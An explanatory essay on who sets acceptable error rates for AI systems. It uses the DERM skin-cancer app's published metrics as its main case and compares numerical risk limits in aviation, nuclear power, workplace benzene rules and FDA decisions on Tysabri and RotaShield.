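# Who decides how many AI mistakes are acceptable, and on what basis

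## What an acceptable error rate has to specify

An AI system that is 99% accurate makes 10 mistakes in every thousand decisions. Anyone who uses it accepts those 10, whether or not they write the figure down. The acceptable error rate is the highest frequency of a stated kind of mistake at which people may still use a system. It often takes the form of an acceptance threshold, the measured performance a system must reach to be deployed or kept in use.

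A usable limit on errors has to specify the kind of error, its severity, the denominator (what the errors are counted against), the groups in which errors are counted, and the certainty of the measurement. A figure such as "99% accurate" specifies little of this. If a cancer screening system makes 10 mistakes in 1,000, those mistakes could be missed tumours or healthy people sent for a needless scan, and they could fall evenly on everyone or mostly on one group. The 1,000 could be decisions, patients, or only the patients who were ill. The figure is also far less certain if it comes from one mistake in 100 tests than from 1,000 in 100,000.

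### A skin cancer app and its 99.8%

All five can be applied to DERM, a system from the British company Skin Analytics. A technician photographs a mole or other skin lesion with a smartphone, and the software returns a suspected diagnosis almost immediately. *AI skin cancer detection app claims 99.8% accuracy rate* (2025), a short Associated Press report whose headline continues "in ruling out cancer", made the system widely known.

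*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) uses the base rate, which is how common the thing sought is among the people or cases examined, to show how little a high accuracy can mean. Melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, has a very low base rate in the general population. In a trial of a skin-checking app reported in The Hospitalist, 0.26% of one group and 0.31% of the other had a confirmed melanoma. A program that always answered "no cancer" would have been right about 99.7% of the time in that trial while missing every melanoma.

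The warning about accuracy is sound, but the 99.8% appears to measure something else. The consultancy Edge Health examined DERM's record in NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), which covers 33,693 lesions from ten hospital pathways:

| | DERM marked it as melanoma | DERM marked it as not melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 776 | 59 |
| Not melanoma | 5,973 | 26,885 |

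The 59 false negatives are melanomas the system missed, and the 5,973 false positives are lesions it wrongly flagged. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system finds, here 776 of 835, or 92.9%. Specificity is the share of lesions without the condition that it correctly clears, here 26,885 of 32,858, or 81.8%. The advertised 99.8% is the negative predictive value, the share of "not melanoma" answers that were correct. MedicalBrief printed it next to 98.9% for dermatologists, the same pair of negative predictive values that NHS England's report compares.

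DERM's accuracy, the share of all its answers that were right, works out to 82.1%. A program that always answered "no" would be useless, yet it would have scored 97.5% on the same lesions, about 15 points higher.

A system that labeled every lesion as not melanoma would have a negative predictive value of 97.5%, so DERM's advertised 99.8% does show that it adds something. But negative predictive value also depends on the base rate. Melanomas made up 2.5% of these lesions. If they had made up 20%, a system with the same sensitivity and specificity would have had a negative predictive value of about 97.9%. A clinic that sees more melanoma therefore can't assume the 99.8% applies to its patients.

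### Counting the 59 misses

Even the number of misses depends on how a miss is defined. DERM gave 19 of the 59 melanomas another worrying label, such as a different skin cancer, so they still went to a dermatologist. It did not flag the other 40 at all. Sensitivity is 92.9% if the 19 count as missed and 95.2% if they count as caught. Skin Analytics has a sensitivity target of 95% for melanoma, so whether these results met it would depend entirely on the definition.

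Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, separates failure from harm for this reason. He writes the expected loss from a given kind of failure as a product:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of that harm

The 19 mislabelled melanomas add to the first factor, and the dermatologist's review limits the second. An error rate is only the first factor, so two systems with the same rate can do very different amounts of damage. The formula also leaves out harm that arises without a technical failure, through misuse or a system working as intended, which Srivastava treats separately.

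The 40 also vary in severity. In 25 of them, the cancer was still confined to the top layer of the skin, and in the other 15 it had become invasive. DERM made 59, 40 or 15 serious misses, depending on what counts as serious.

Some evaluators put numbers on severity. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical advice from AI, weights mild, moderate and severe harms in the ratio 1:8:24. It also distinguishes harms of commission, where the system recommends something inappropriate, from harms of omission, where it fails to recommend something the patient needs. According to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors in that test, so a limit that covered only wrong statements would miss most of them.

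Then there is the denominator. The 59 misses come to 1.8 per thousand lesions examined, 2.2 per thousand lesions that DERM marked as not melanoma, and 71 per thousand melanomas. All three are correct. Someone who has just been told that a mole is harmless would want the 2.2; someone who does have melanoma is in the group where the rate is 71. A rate per decision also hides volume. According to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, doctors referred more than 650,000 people for urgent skin cancer checks in 2023/24. At 40 unflagged melanomas in 29,778 cases, putting all of them through DERM would mean roughly 870 unflagged melanomas a year. (Dermatologists miss melanomas too, so this is no argument against DERM by itself.)

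The choice of cases can change an error rate more than any improvement to the software. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence* (McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues) describes what seems to be the same tool. It could have avoided nearly nine in ten assessments of lesions that clinicians had diagnosed as benign, but only about one in four unnecessary biopsies. Presumably doctors biopsy the lesions that look suspicious, and those are hard for software to classify too.

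Error rates can also differ between groups of patients. DERM missed no melanoma among 976 lesions on the two darkest skin types. With so few cases, the true share of melanomas among the lesions it clears on darker skin could still be as high as 0.6%, compared with the 0.2% found on lighter skin. NHS England recommends that a clinician check DERM's result for every patient with black or brown skin during a three-year trial period, because these patients make up fewer of the cases so far.

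### How much a clean record proves

The 0.6% is a confidence bound: the worst true error rate still compatible with the test results, at a stated level of confidence. When a test turns up no errors at all, there is a simple way to estimate it. Suppose the true error rate is p and the trials are independent. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound at 95% confidence is the p for which this chance has fallen to 5%:

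(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication, and gave it as valid for series of more than 30. A thousand tests without an error are still consistent with a true rate of 3 errors per thousand. Srivastava calculates that showing a rate is below 10%, 1% or 0.1% takes 29, 299 or 2,995 error-free trials, respectively. Showing that a rate is ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials, which is why driverless cars need so many test miles.

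The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials. The bound is looser there because each subgroup has fewer tests. A developer that runs 3,000 tests and finds no errors can put the overall error rate below 1 in 1,000. If only 60 of those tests involved people over 80, it can only put that group's rate below 1 in 20.

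An error rate calculated from tests is reliable only if the tests resemble real use and the testers would have noticed an error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

It also assumes that the testers know which failure they are counting, but an AI agent that can browse, run code and delete files may fail in ways nobody listed. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next output contains a failure unlike any seen so far. The developer tests case by case and stops once the bound falls below a chosen tolerance. An ordinary confidence bound loses its guarantee if the tester keeps checking it and stops at a convenient moment,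 but this one is designed to remain valid. The developer still has to choose the tolerance and the confidence level.

### Where a limit can come from

One possible basis is an absolute ceiling, where a regulator sets a maximum error rate. This is easy to state and check. Its main weakness is that it ignores the error rate of whatever people use now, so it can keep out a system that errs less often.

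An acceptable error rate can also be set by comparison with the human baseline, the error rate of people doing the same task. This comparison is appealing where a machine takes over existing work, but people's error rates differ, so someone has to decide whether the machine must match the average practitioner or the best one. It also carries over whatever error rate the profession has got used to.

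Under a cost-benefit standard, errors would be acceptable as long as using the system does more good than harm. Judging that requires a common scale for outcomes such as deaths, waiting times and money, and many people doubt that one exists. The people who benefit may also be different from the people who are harmed.

ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") requires an operator to keep reducing a risk until the cost of further reduction would grossly exceed the benefit. "Grossly" has no set numerical value, and the operator usually knows far more about the costs than anyone in a position to object.

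The last basis is agreement among those affected. NHS England recommends that patients give informed consent before DERM analyses their images. Consent lets a patient refuse the system, but it doesn't set the acceptable error rate. A group that tried to set one might not agree, because people who fear a missed cancer have reason to want different limits from people who fear needless surgery.

DERM's proposed standard is based on human performance, and that baseline depends on which studies are used. Edge Health pooled 19 studies of dermatologists who saw patients face to face and found a negative predictive value of 98.0%. Melanoma was more common in those studies than among DERM's patients, so Edge Health narrowed the comparison to the two studies with a similar base rate. That gave 98.9%, and it suggested 99% as a target for AI. The adjustment is reasonable, but it leaves a national benchmark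 based on 1,714 lesions.

The larger problem is that the 99% target, used alone, would permit many more missed melanomas than it suggests. With 26,885 lesions correctly cleared, DERM could have missed about 270 of the 835 melanomas, nearly a third, and still have met the target. NHS England's report calls the standard a starting point and says that sensitivity and specificity should count as well.

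### Four choices inside a performance test

Someone has to turn the basis for accepting errors into a test that a system can pass or fail. The EU AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy of high-risk systems but doesn't give a number. In response, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues say that designing such a test involves four choices: selecting metrics, balancing them, measuring them and setting the threshold. They argue that each choice looks technical but includes a judgement about whose harm matters and how much.

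The choice of metric determines which errors count. Plain accuracy counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm equally. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, leaves out missed cases. A developer can instead give the worse kind of error more weight, but then has to specify how many needless examinations are as bad as one untreated cancer. Some philosophers deny that any such number exists.

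When there are several metrics, they have to be balanced against each other. The F-score is a common way to do this. It combines precision and sensitivity into one number, with a parameter that shifts the emphasis between them. Because the parameter's effect is not linear, an outsider can't easily tell from the score how much priority the developer gave to missed cases. Such a priority can also arise almost by accident. *First, do NOHARM* uses weights of 1:8:24 because they kept the ranking of AI models stable. That is a sensible aim for a league table, but it doesn't show that a severe harm is three times as bad as a moderate one. Reporting each metric separately is more open, but the threshold chosen for each one still reflects a priority.

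Measuring an error rate requires choosing test cases. Developers usually try to give the test set the same proportions of groups, such as men and women or healthy and ill people, as the full data. Doing this for sex, ethnicity, age and diagnosis all at once takes a very large dataset, so they compromise, often by matching each proportion separately without matching the combinations. In the paper's example, performance for Black women may then go unmeasured even though the set looks balanced on both sex and ethnicity. Whoever chooses which characteristics to balance therefore also determines which groups' errors are measured.

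Setting the threshold is the most openly moral step, since it fixes how much harm is tolerable. The threshold depends heavily on the system's job. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that software replacing a dermatologist's yearly check of high-risk patients should outperform dermatologists, while software that only supplements visits to a general practitioner might not need to perform as well. They also ask how much of the uncertainty range has to meet the threshold. At one of DERM's sites, with 38 lesions, the system missed nothing, but the uncertainty range for its negative predictive value extended down to 88.4%. That site would pass if only the measured value had to reach 99%, but fail if the lower bound had to. The first rule exposes patients to the risk of a bad system, while the second makes them wait for a system that may be good.

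The paper concludes from this that uniform thresholds "cannot work" under the AI Act. That seems right for a single number covering every high-risk use, but it is still possible to set a number for one use. Edge Health did so for one task, one disease and one base rate, and because the figure is written down, others can work out how many melanomas it would allow to be missed.

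## Numerical limits in aviation, nuclear power and workplace chemicals

Regulators of aircraft, nuclear reactors and toxic chemicals set tolerable rates of death decades before anyone needed such a figure for AI. These rates are risk thresholds, which are limits expressed in terms of the likelihood and severity of a harm. Most were derived by dividing an existing death rate by ten, a hundred or a thousand.

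### One in a billion flight hours

On an airliner, a catastrophic failure condition may occur at most about once in a billion flight hours. A failure condition is a fault, or a combination of faults, classed by its effect on the aircraft. A catastrophic one would normally destroy the plane and kill people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, gives the history of the figure in its guidance for manufacturers. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), British regulators worked it out for the supersonic airliner Concorde, starting in the 1960s:

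- Severe accidents were happening about once per million flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour.
- The regulators attributed roughly a tenth of these to aircraft systems, so accidents of that kind should stay below 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one in 10 million hours.
- They assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share: 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one in a billion hours.

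European regulators used the same starting figures. The Joint Aviation Authorities' *AMJ 25.1309* bases the one-in-a-million figure on "historical evidence" and attributes about 10% of the total to systems.

The accident rate and the share due to systems were rough estimates based on experience, but the figure of 100 conditions was chosen for convenience. The British regulators had found it impractical to analyse every hazard and add up the probabilities, and a fixed limit for each condition avoided the need to add them up. If an aircraft had 1,000 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, its systems alone would cause one accident per million hours, the same as the earlier rate from all causes combined.

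The derivation makes a modest moral claim, that the systems of a new aircraft should not kill people more often than those of existing aircraft did. It does not estimate what risk passengers would accept. Because the limit is per hour, more flying means more accidents. At one in 10 million hours, a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would have about five systems accidents a year. The FAA says its values are not accident-rate goals or expectations.

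The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and has kept the numbers because it considers the safety achieved in service acceptable. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the European regulator plans to apply the one-in-a-billion figure to new electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry passengers over congested areas. Those aircraft have no 1960s accident record and presumably a different number of ways to fail, so the original derivation does little to justify the figure for them.

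No manufacturer can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion flight hours by test flying. By the rule of three, it would take about three billion hours without the failure, or 340,000 years of nonstop flying by a single aircraft. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts. Suppose two hydraulic systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the plane crashes only if both fail in the same hour. If the failures are independent, the probability of a crash is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, a tenth of the limit. But if one in every thousand failures of the first system also disables the second, say because a burst tyre cuts both lines, the probability is about 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁸, ten times the limit. The FAA therefore wants manufacturers to study shared causes separately, including fires, bird strikes, maintenance errors and equipment packed too closely together.

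The rule that no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is, also takes priority over the numerical limit. Even a calculated probability below one in a billion doesn't exempt a failure from this rule if experience indicates that it can happen. Anyone who wants to copy the aviation rule for AI would have to copy these conditions too.

### The American nuclear safety goals

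In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress called for "adequate protection" of public health and safety but didn't define it, leaving regulators to set any numerical limit for nuclear reactors. Nobody had a method for calculating a reactor's overall risk until 1975, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

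The push for numerical goals came after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing panel of technical experts, drafted a first set in 1980. The draft tentatively valued preventing a later cancer death at $1 million and an early death at $5 million. It also gave slightly more weight to deaths in a single accident than to the same number spread over many accidents. Industry bodies made their own proposals. The Atomic Industrial Forum suggested limiting the added risk of death for the most exposed neighbour to 1 in 100,000 a year. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute proposed an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 and a design target of 1 in 100 million.

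The commissioners adopted the final policy in August 1986. Its main goal is that people should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from a nuclear plant, and two numbers are used to judge whether plants achieve this:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
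- For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

The NRC considered 0.1% low enough that people living near a plant would have no special concern. It added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant, so the figure includes a margin of unknown size.

An earlier version of the cancer goal covered everyone within 50 miles of the plant. Radiation exposure would be concentrated close to the plant, so averaging over the larger area would have made the same reactor look safer.

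The earlier version also said that a large-scale core melt should happen less than once in 10,000 years of reactor operation, which for 100 reactors means less than once a century. The 1986 policy dropped this and proposed, for further study, that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. NRC staff tried for years to define a "large release" but gave up in 1993, after finding that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was meant to stand in for.

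The NRC decided in 1990 that calculated risks were too uncertain for its numerical goals to serve as licensing requirements. It uses the goals to judge whether its regulations as a whole are strict enough. Under Part 53, its new licensing framework for reactors, however, applicants have to demonstrate an appropriate level of safety using "comprehensive risk metrics", according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' summary, *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026).

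### The British tolerability limits

British limits grew out of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led it, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE published them in 1988 and revised them in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992). HSE distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable" risk. People tolerate a risk for the sake of some benefit, trusting that someone is controlling it and will reduce it further where possible. They accept a risk if they are content to leave it as it is.

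| Annual risk of death | What the figure is for | What HSE compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that any large group of workers should bear | Risks already common in the most dangerous ordinary jobs, such as roofing and mining |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that any member of the public should bear from a large industrial plant | A tenth of the workers' limit; roughly the risk of dying in a traffic accident |
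| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for new nuclear power stations | A proposal from the Hinkley Point inquiry, which new stations could broadly achieve |
| 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | Roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home |

An operator must reduce a risk that falls between the limit of tolerability and the broadly acceptable level to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The higher the risk, the more the operator is expected to do to reduce it. If the risk is already close to the broadly acceptable level, the operator may not have to spend anything.

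HSE based the limit for workers on the risks some of them already faced. For roofers and miners the risk was around 1 in 1,000, so HSE thought it reasonable to draw the line there and treated fishermen, divers and helicopter pilots, who faced more, as exceptions. HSE gave even less argument for the public's limit. It thought it "clear" that this should be at least ten times lower, and observed that the result happens to match the risk of dying on the roads.

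Michael Barnes, who led the Hinkley Point inquiry, suggested limiting the average risk to a plant's workers to 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE declined to make this a standard of tolerability because the average depends on who is counted. Including staff who never work with radiation would lower the average without making anyone safer.

HSE put the average British risk of fatal cancer at 1 in 300 a year. The American cancer goal, set at 0.1% of the cancer risk, would therefore be 1 in 300,000 in Britain, about 30 times stricter than the British limit for the public and three times stricter than the benchmark for new stations. The comparison is rough because the American goal is an average over everyone within 10 miles, while the British limit protects each individual. ALARP is also meant to push the actual risk well below the British limit.

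American rules contain a similar duty to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". In July 2026 the NRC proposed removing that wording while keeping the specific exposure limits, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026). If the proposal becomes final, an operator already within the limits will presumably have less reason to reduce exposure further.

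### Benzene and the meaning of "significant"

In 1980 the US Supreme Court had to decide how large a risk must be before a regulator may act on it. Two years earlier, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene is an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. OSHA had no estimate of how many workers benzene was killing at 10 parts per million. Its policy was to presume that no level of a carcinogen is safe and to set the limit as low as was feasible for industry. OSHA estimated that the new rule would require about $266 million of investment and reduce exposure for 35,000 workers.

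The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against OSHA. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for a plurality of the justices, short of a majority. He read the Occupational Safety and Health Act as permitting a new limit only if it would reduce a significant risk to workers. OSHA therefore had to show, with substantial evidence, that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million more likely than not posed a significant risk to health. It could not require industry to prove that a safe level existed.

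Stevens wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying from cancer after a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well see a significant risk if regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene had a one in a thousand chance of being fatal. The second risk is a million times the first, and the plurality did not say where between them a risk becomes significant. It said that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket", that OSHA should decide in the first instance what counts as significant, and that the agency's evidence need not approach scientific certainty.

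The comparison is also less clear than it looks, because the two figures cover different amounts of exposure. The one in a billion is the risk per drink, so someone who drank eight glasses a day for 70 years would have about 200,000 drinks and a total risk of around 1 in 5,000. The one in a thousand is the risk from "regular inhalation" over an unstated period.

OSHA might have been able to meet the test. Industry witnesses had testified that, on the most cautious assumptions, existing exposures would kill at most two out of about 30,000 workers every six years. That is a risk of 1 in 90,000 a year, or about 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year career, which is close to Stevens's example of a significant risk. But OSHA rejected the figure because it did not think the data could support an estimate. The plurality expressed no view on what the evidence could have shown.

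Stevens acknowledged that the ruling could do harm. "If you win this case, somebody may die as a result," he said at oral argument, according to *The Benzene Case*, a law review note. He also argued in his opinion that if OSHA could impose enormous costs without first finding a significant risk, Congress might have given it more legislative authority than the Constitution allows.

### How much say the public had

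Concorde's regulators and engineers seem to have consulted the public least. The FAA's account of how they reached the limit of one in a billion mentions no consultation outside the regulators.

The NRC went much further. Its advisory committee had treated choosing the limits as a mainly social and political task, separate from the technical work of estimating risks. In 1981 the NRC held two workshops with people from industry, universities and public interest groups. It published a draft for comment in 1982 and put a revised version through a two-year trial. The wording and distances changed, but the 0.1% stayed the same from the first draft to the final policy. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* reports that the NRC received 158 comments when it consulted on Part 53, including some from the reactor maker Westinghouse and the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry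 group. The NRC then changed a proposal on health objectives, among other things.

HSE made the strongest statement of principle, that final judgements about tolerable risk belong to the people who bear it as well as to experts. In practice, few of those people took part. A minister told Parliament that 24 organisations and individuals had commented on the 1988 document (Hansard, 1988). The Hinkley Point inquiry had more visible influence, since HSE took its benchmark for new nuclear stations from it.

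OSHA held public hearings on benzene in 1977, but it asked for comments on whether 1 part per million was the lowest feasible limit, not on whether 10 parts per million was dangerous. People could therefore argue about what industry could manage, but OSHA treated how much risk was tolerable as already settled. The justices had no reason to consult the public on a limit, because they were deciding what Congress had meant rather than setting one.

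### Limits that nobody can check directly

Many of these limits are too low to verify by waiting for accidents. Showing that a reactor design melts down less than once in 10,000 years would take about 30,000 reactor-years without a meltdown, or 300 years for 100 reactors. An increase of 0.1% in cancer deaths near a plant would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. Regulators therefore have to rely on models, and critics doubt that the models are good enough.

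The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American advocacy group, compared the calculated risks of similar nuclear plants. Sequoyah and Watts Bar in Tennessee have the same reactor design and owner, yet an accident at Watts Bar was originally calculated to be about 13 times more likely. After some recalculation, it was only twice as likely. Unless the plant had changed a great deal, at least one of those results was badly wrong. The group also reported that a backup shutdown system in General Electric reactors had been much less reliable in use than calculated. This is stronger evidence against the calculations because it compares them with experience.

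Models are also less reliable for risks that are hard to quantify. The NRC left sabotage out of its 1983 goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. HSE concluded that good design could keep human factors from making a large release more than ten times as likely. That may be right, but a tenfold increase is as large as the gap between one British limit and the next.

The NRC's advisory committee accepted much of this criticism. In 1987 it wrote of a "fundamental inability to accurately predict and calculate precise values of risk". According to the NRC history, it replied that regulators and industry would still make more balanced and consistent decisions with the goals and models than without them. An engineer who has to meet a target must list the ways a plant can fail and work out which contribute most to the risk. The committee also wanted separate targets for preventing core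 damage and for containing it. The chance of core damage should be less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the chance of a large release if damage occurred should be less than 1 in 10. With separate targets, a designer can't justify a weak containment building by claiming that a meltdown is very unlikely.

This supports using models to compare designs, since many errors will affect both sides of the comparison. It gives less support to telling a plant's neighbours that their risk is below 1 in 100,000, because that depends on the absolute number being right. Aviation's overall limit is easier to check, because airliners fly enough hours to show whether systems accidents as a whole are staying below one in 10 million, though nobody can check the limit of one in a billion for each failure condition.

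## Drug approval: a side effect of one in a thousand

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, sets no maximum rate of serious side effects. By law, a company must show that its drug is safe and provide substantial evidence that it works. Almost all useful drugs carry some risk, so the FDA treats a drug as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks for the people who will take it. For biological products, such as vaccines and antibodies, FDA regulations define safety partly by the recipient's condition.

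Under this standard, the FDA let the multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab (Tysabri) return to the market, although about one patient in a thousand was expected to develop an often fatal brain infection. Seven years earlier, RotaShield, a vaccine for infants, had left the market over a bowel complication that was five to ten times rarer.

### Approval and suspension

In multiple sclerosis (MS), the immune system attacks the coating of nerves in the brain and spinal cord. Most patients have relapses, and many become disabled. Natalizumab, an antibody infused every four weeks, probably works by keeping white blood cells out of the brain, which may also weaken the brain's defences against infection.

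The FDA approved the drug on 23 November 2004, based on one year of results from two-year trials. Patients taking it alone had 0.25 relapses a year, compared with 0.74 on a placebo, according to the FDA's *Natalizumab (Tysabri) for Multiple Sclerosis* (2006), a briefing for outside advisers. That was about twice the effect of the standard drugs. The FDA used accelerated approval, a procedure for treatments that offer a meaningful advantage in serious illness, and required the maker, Biogen Idec, to finish the trials.

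By then 1,617 people with MS had taken natalizumab in trials, with no known case of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML). In PML, a common and usually dormant virus attacks the brain, mostly in people with weakened immune systems. By the rule of three, zero cases among 1,617 patients is still compatible with a true rate of 1.9 per thousand. One man who had taken natalizumab for Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, had also already died of PML, in December 2003. His doctors thought he had a brain tumour, and Biogen Idec discovered the PML only when it reviewed its trials in 2005.

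That review followed two cases among MS patients, which Biogen Idec reported to the FDA in February 2005. One of the patients died that month. The company voluntarily withdrew the drug on 28 February, after discussions with the FDA. About 7,000 patients had received up to three doses during the drug's three months on sale.

### An estimate from three cases

To look for more cases, researchers then examined 3,116 people who had taken natalizumab in trials, scanned their brains and referred 44 suspicious cases to a panel of experts. NIH's *Evaluation of Patients Treated With Natalizumab Finds No New Cases* (2006) reports that the panel confirmed only the three known ones. That gave a risk of about 1 in 1,000 for patients treated for an average of 17.9 months. *Natalizumab treatment for multiple sclerosis*, a set of recommendations for doctors, gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 2.8 per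 thousand, or 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 360. The range is wide because there were so few cases.

Even this interval accounted only for chance. Both MS patients had taken the drug for more than two years. About 1,000 of the MS patients whom researchers re-examined had also taken it that long, but only 279 had received 36 or more of the four-weekly infusions, so there was little evidence about longer use. *Uncertainty in Benefit and Risk* (Temple, 2014), a presentation by a senior FDA official, lists a possible rise in the rate with longer use as a major uncertainty. All three patients had also taken other drugs that affect the immune system, so nobody knew how risky natalizumab was by itself.

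The benefit was much better established. After two years, disability had worsened in 29% of patients on the placebo and 17% of those on natalizumab alone. Treating 1,000 such patients for two years would therefore keep disability from worsening in about 120 of them and prevent about 1,000 relapses, but it would also cause perhaps one or two cases of PML. These figures look very favourable, but they don't establish how many relapses are as bad as one fatal infection. FDA staff wrote that it was unclear for which patients the balance would be acceptable, and asked the advisers to discuss it and vote.

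### Patients at the hearing

The advisory committee met in public on 7 and 8 March 2006 and heard three hours of public testimony on the first day. BioWorld reported that most speakers were patients or their relatives, and that nearly all of those wanted the drug back. Heather Smith, a patient from Indiana, said patients had the right to "create their own risk-benefit analysis". Barbara Crooks, who had given up her job as a medical technician and walked with two canes, said she was willing to take a calculated risk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Takes Another Look at MS Drug* (2006).

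The family of Anita Smith, the MS patient who had died, told the committee that her disease had been mild and that she should never have received natalizumab. Free medication had helped persuade her to join the trial. "We were never told Tysabri could result in Anita's death," her husband said in a statement that their daughter read out. Nobody could have warned her about PML when she enrolled in 2002, because nobody had linked it to the drug, but later patients could at least decide knowing about the risk.

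Testimony like this is good evidence of what some patients will risk for a chance to walk, but poor evidence of how often the drug does harm. Wray wrote in *PR View*, an opinion column, that more than 40 patients came. If the drug caused PML in 1 in 1,000 patients, a random group of 40 would have a 96% chance of including nobody with PML. The speakers weren't a random group, either, since people with mild MS had less reason to travel to Maryland and ask for a powerful drug.

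All 12 committee members voted to bring natalizumab back. They voted 7–5 to allow it as a first treatment, according to FDAnews' *Panel Recommends Returning Tysabri to Market*.

### The FDA's decision

The FDA makes the final decision on approval and can depart from an advisory committee's vote. On 5 June 2006 it allowed natalizumab back on sale, under stricter conditions than most of the committee had wanted. According to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)*, the drug was for patients who had not responded adequately to other MS treatments or could not tolerate them, and was to be taken without other MS drugs.

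The FDA also required a restricted programme called TOUCH, which the companies run. Biogen Idec had proposed a voluntary version, but FDA staff wanted participation to be mandatory. Patients, prescribers and infusion centres have to enrol. Before each infusion, staff go through a checklist with the patient, and if any answer is worrying, they can't give the infusion until the prescriber specifically permits it. If a centre doesn't return the checklist, the company generally sends no more of the drug for that patient. In the FDA presentation *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*, Jones and Katz describe these rules and end by asking, "Does it really help?" The programme counts both PML cases and people treated, so the FDA can calculate a rate, but it can't cure the disease.

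The FDA has since adopted a standard framework for this kind of judgement. Reviewers assess how serious the condition is, what other treatments exist, what the benefit is, and what the risks are and how well they can be managed. For each, they set out the evidence, its uncertainties and their conclusion. The framework makes the reasoning easier to follow, but has no formula for turning the four assessments into a decision.

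### A rarer harm that was not tolerated

The RotaShield vaccine protected infants against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. The FDA licensed it on 31 August 1998, and an advisory committee to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended it for routine use in healthy infants. By July 1999 doctors had reported 15 cases of intussusception, in which the bowel folds in on itself and becomes blocked. The CDC recommended postponing vaccination, noting that the next rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, so a short delay would do little harm (CDC 1999).

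Investigators estimated that RotaShield caused one or two extra cases of intussusception per 10,000 infants, according to the CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*. The trials had been too small to establish this. Across 27 trials of several rotavirus vaccines, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants had intussusception, compared with 1 of 4,633 on a placebo, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. About 7,000 infants had received RotaShield itself, so at the estimated rate, about one extra case would have been expected. The committee withdrew its recommendation on 22 October 1999, and the manufacturer took the vaccine off the market.

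The complication was rarer and less severe than PML. Almost all infants recover if treated promptly, though 29 of 57 infants in early reported cases had surgery, according to Relias Media's *Rotavirus Vaccine*.

Counting harms doesn't fully explain the decision. Rotavirus put about 1 in 65 American children in hospital, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, or roughly 150 per 10,000. A vaccine that prevented only a tenth of those stays would have prevented 15 for every one or two bowel obstructions it caused. The CDC explained that intussusception is serious and that oral rehydration, giving a sick child fluids to drink, was thought to prevent most severe complications of rotavirus. Parents therefore had an alternative with no risk of a blocked bowel, while MS patients had only weaker drugs.

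The difference in recipients probably mattered too. Natalizumab's patients were already ill, could judge how bad their disease was, and could refuse the drug. RotaShield was given to healthy babies who could not consent, and it was officially recommended for all infants. Most babies would have recovered from rotavirus without lasting harm, so one injured by the vaccine might otherwise have been fine. Vaccinating every American infant, about four million a year, would have caused some 400 to 800 extra obstructions annually.

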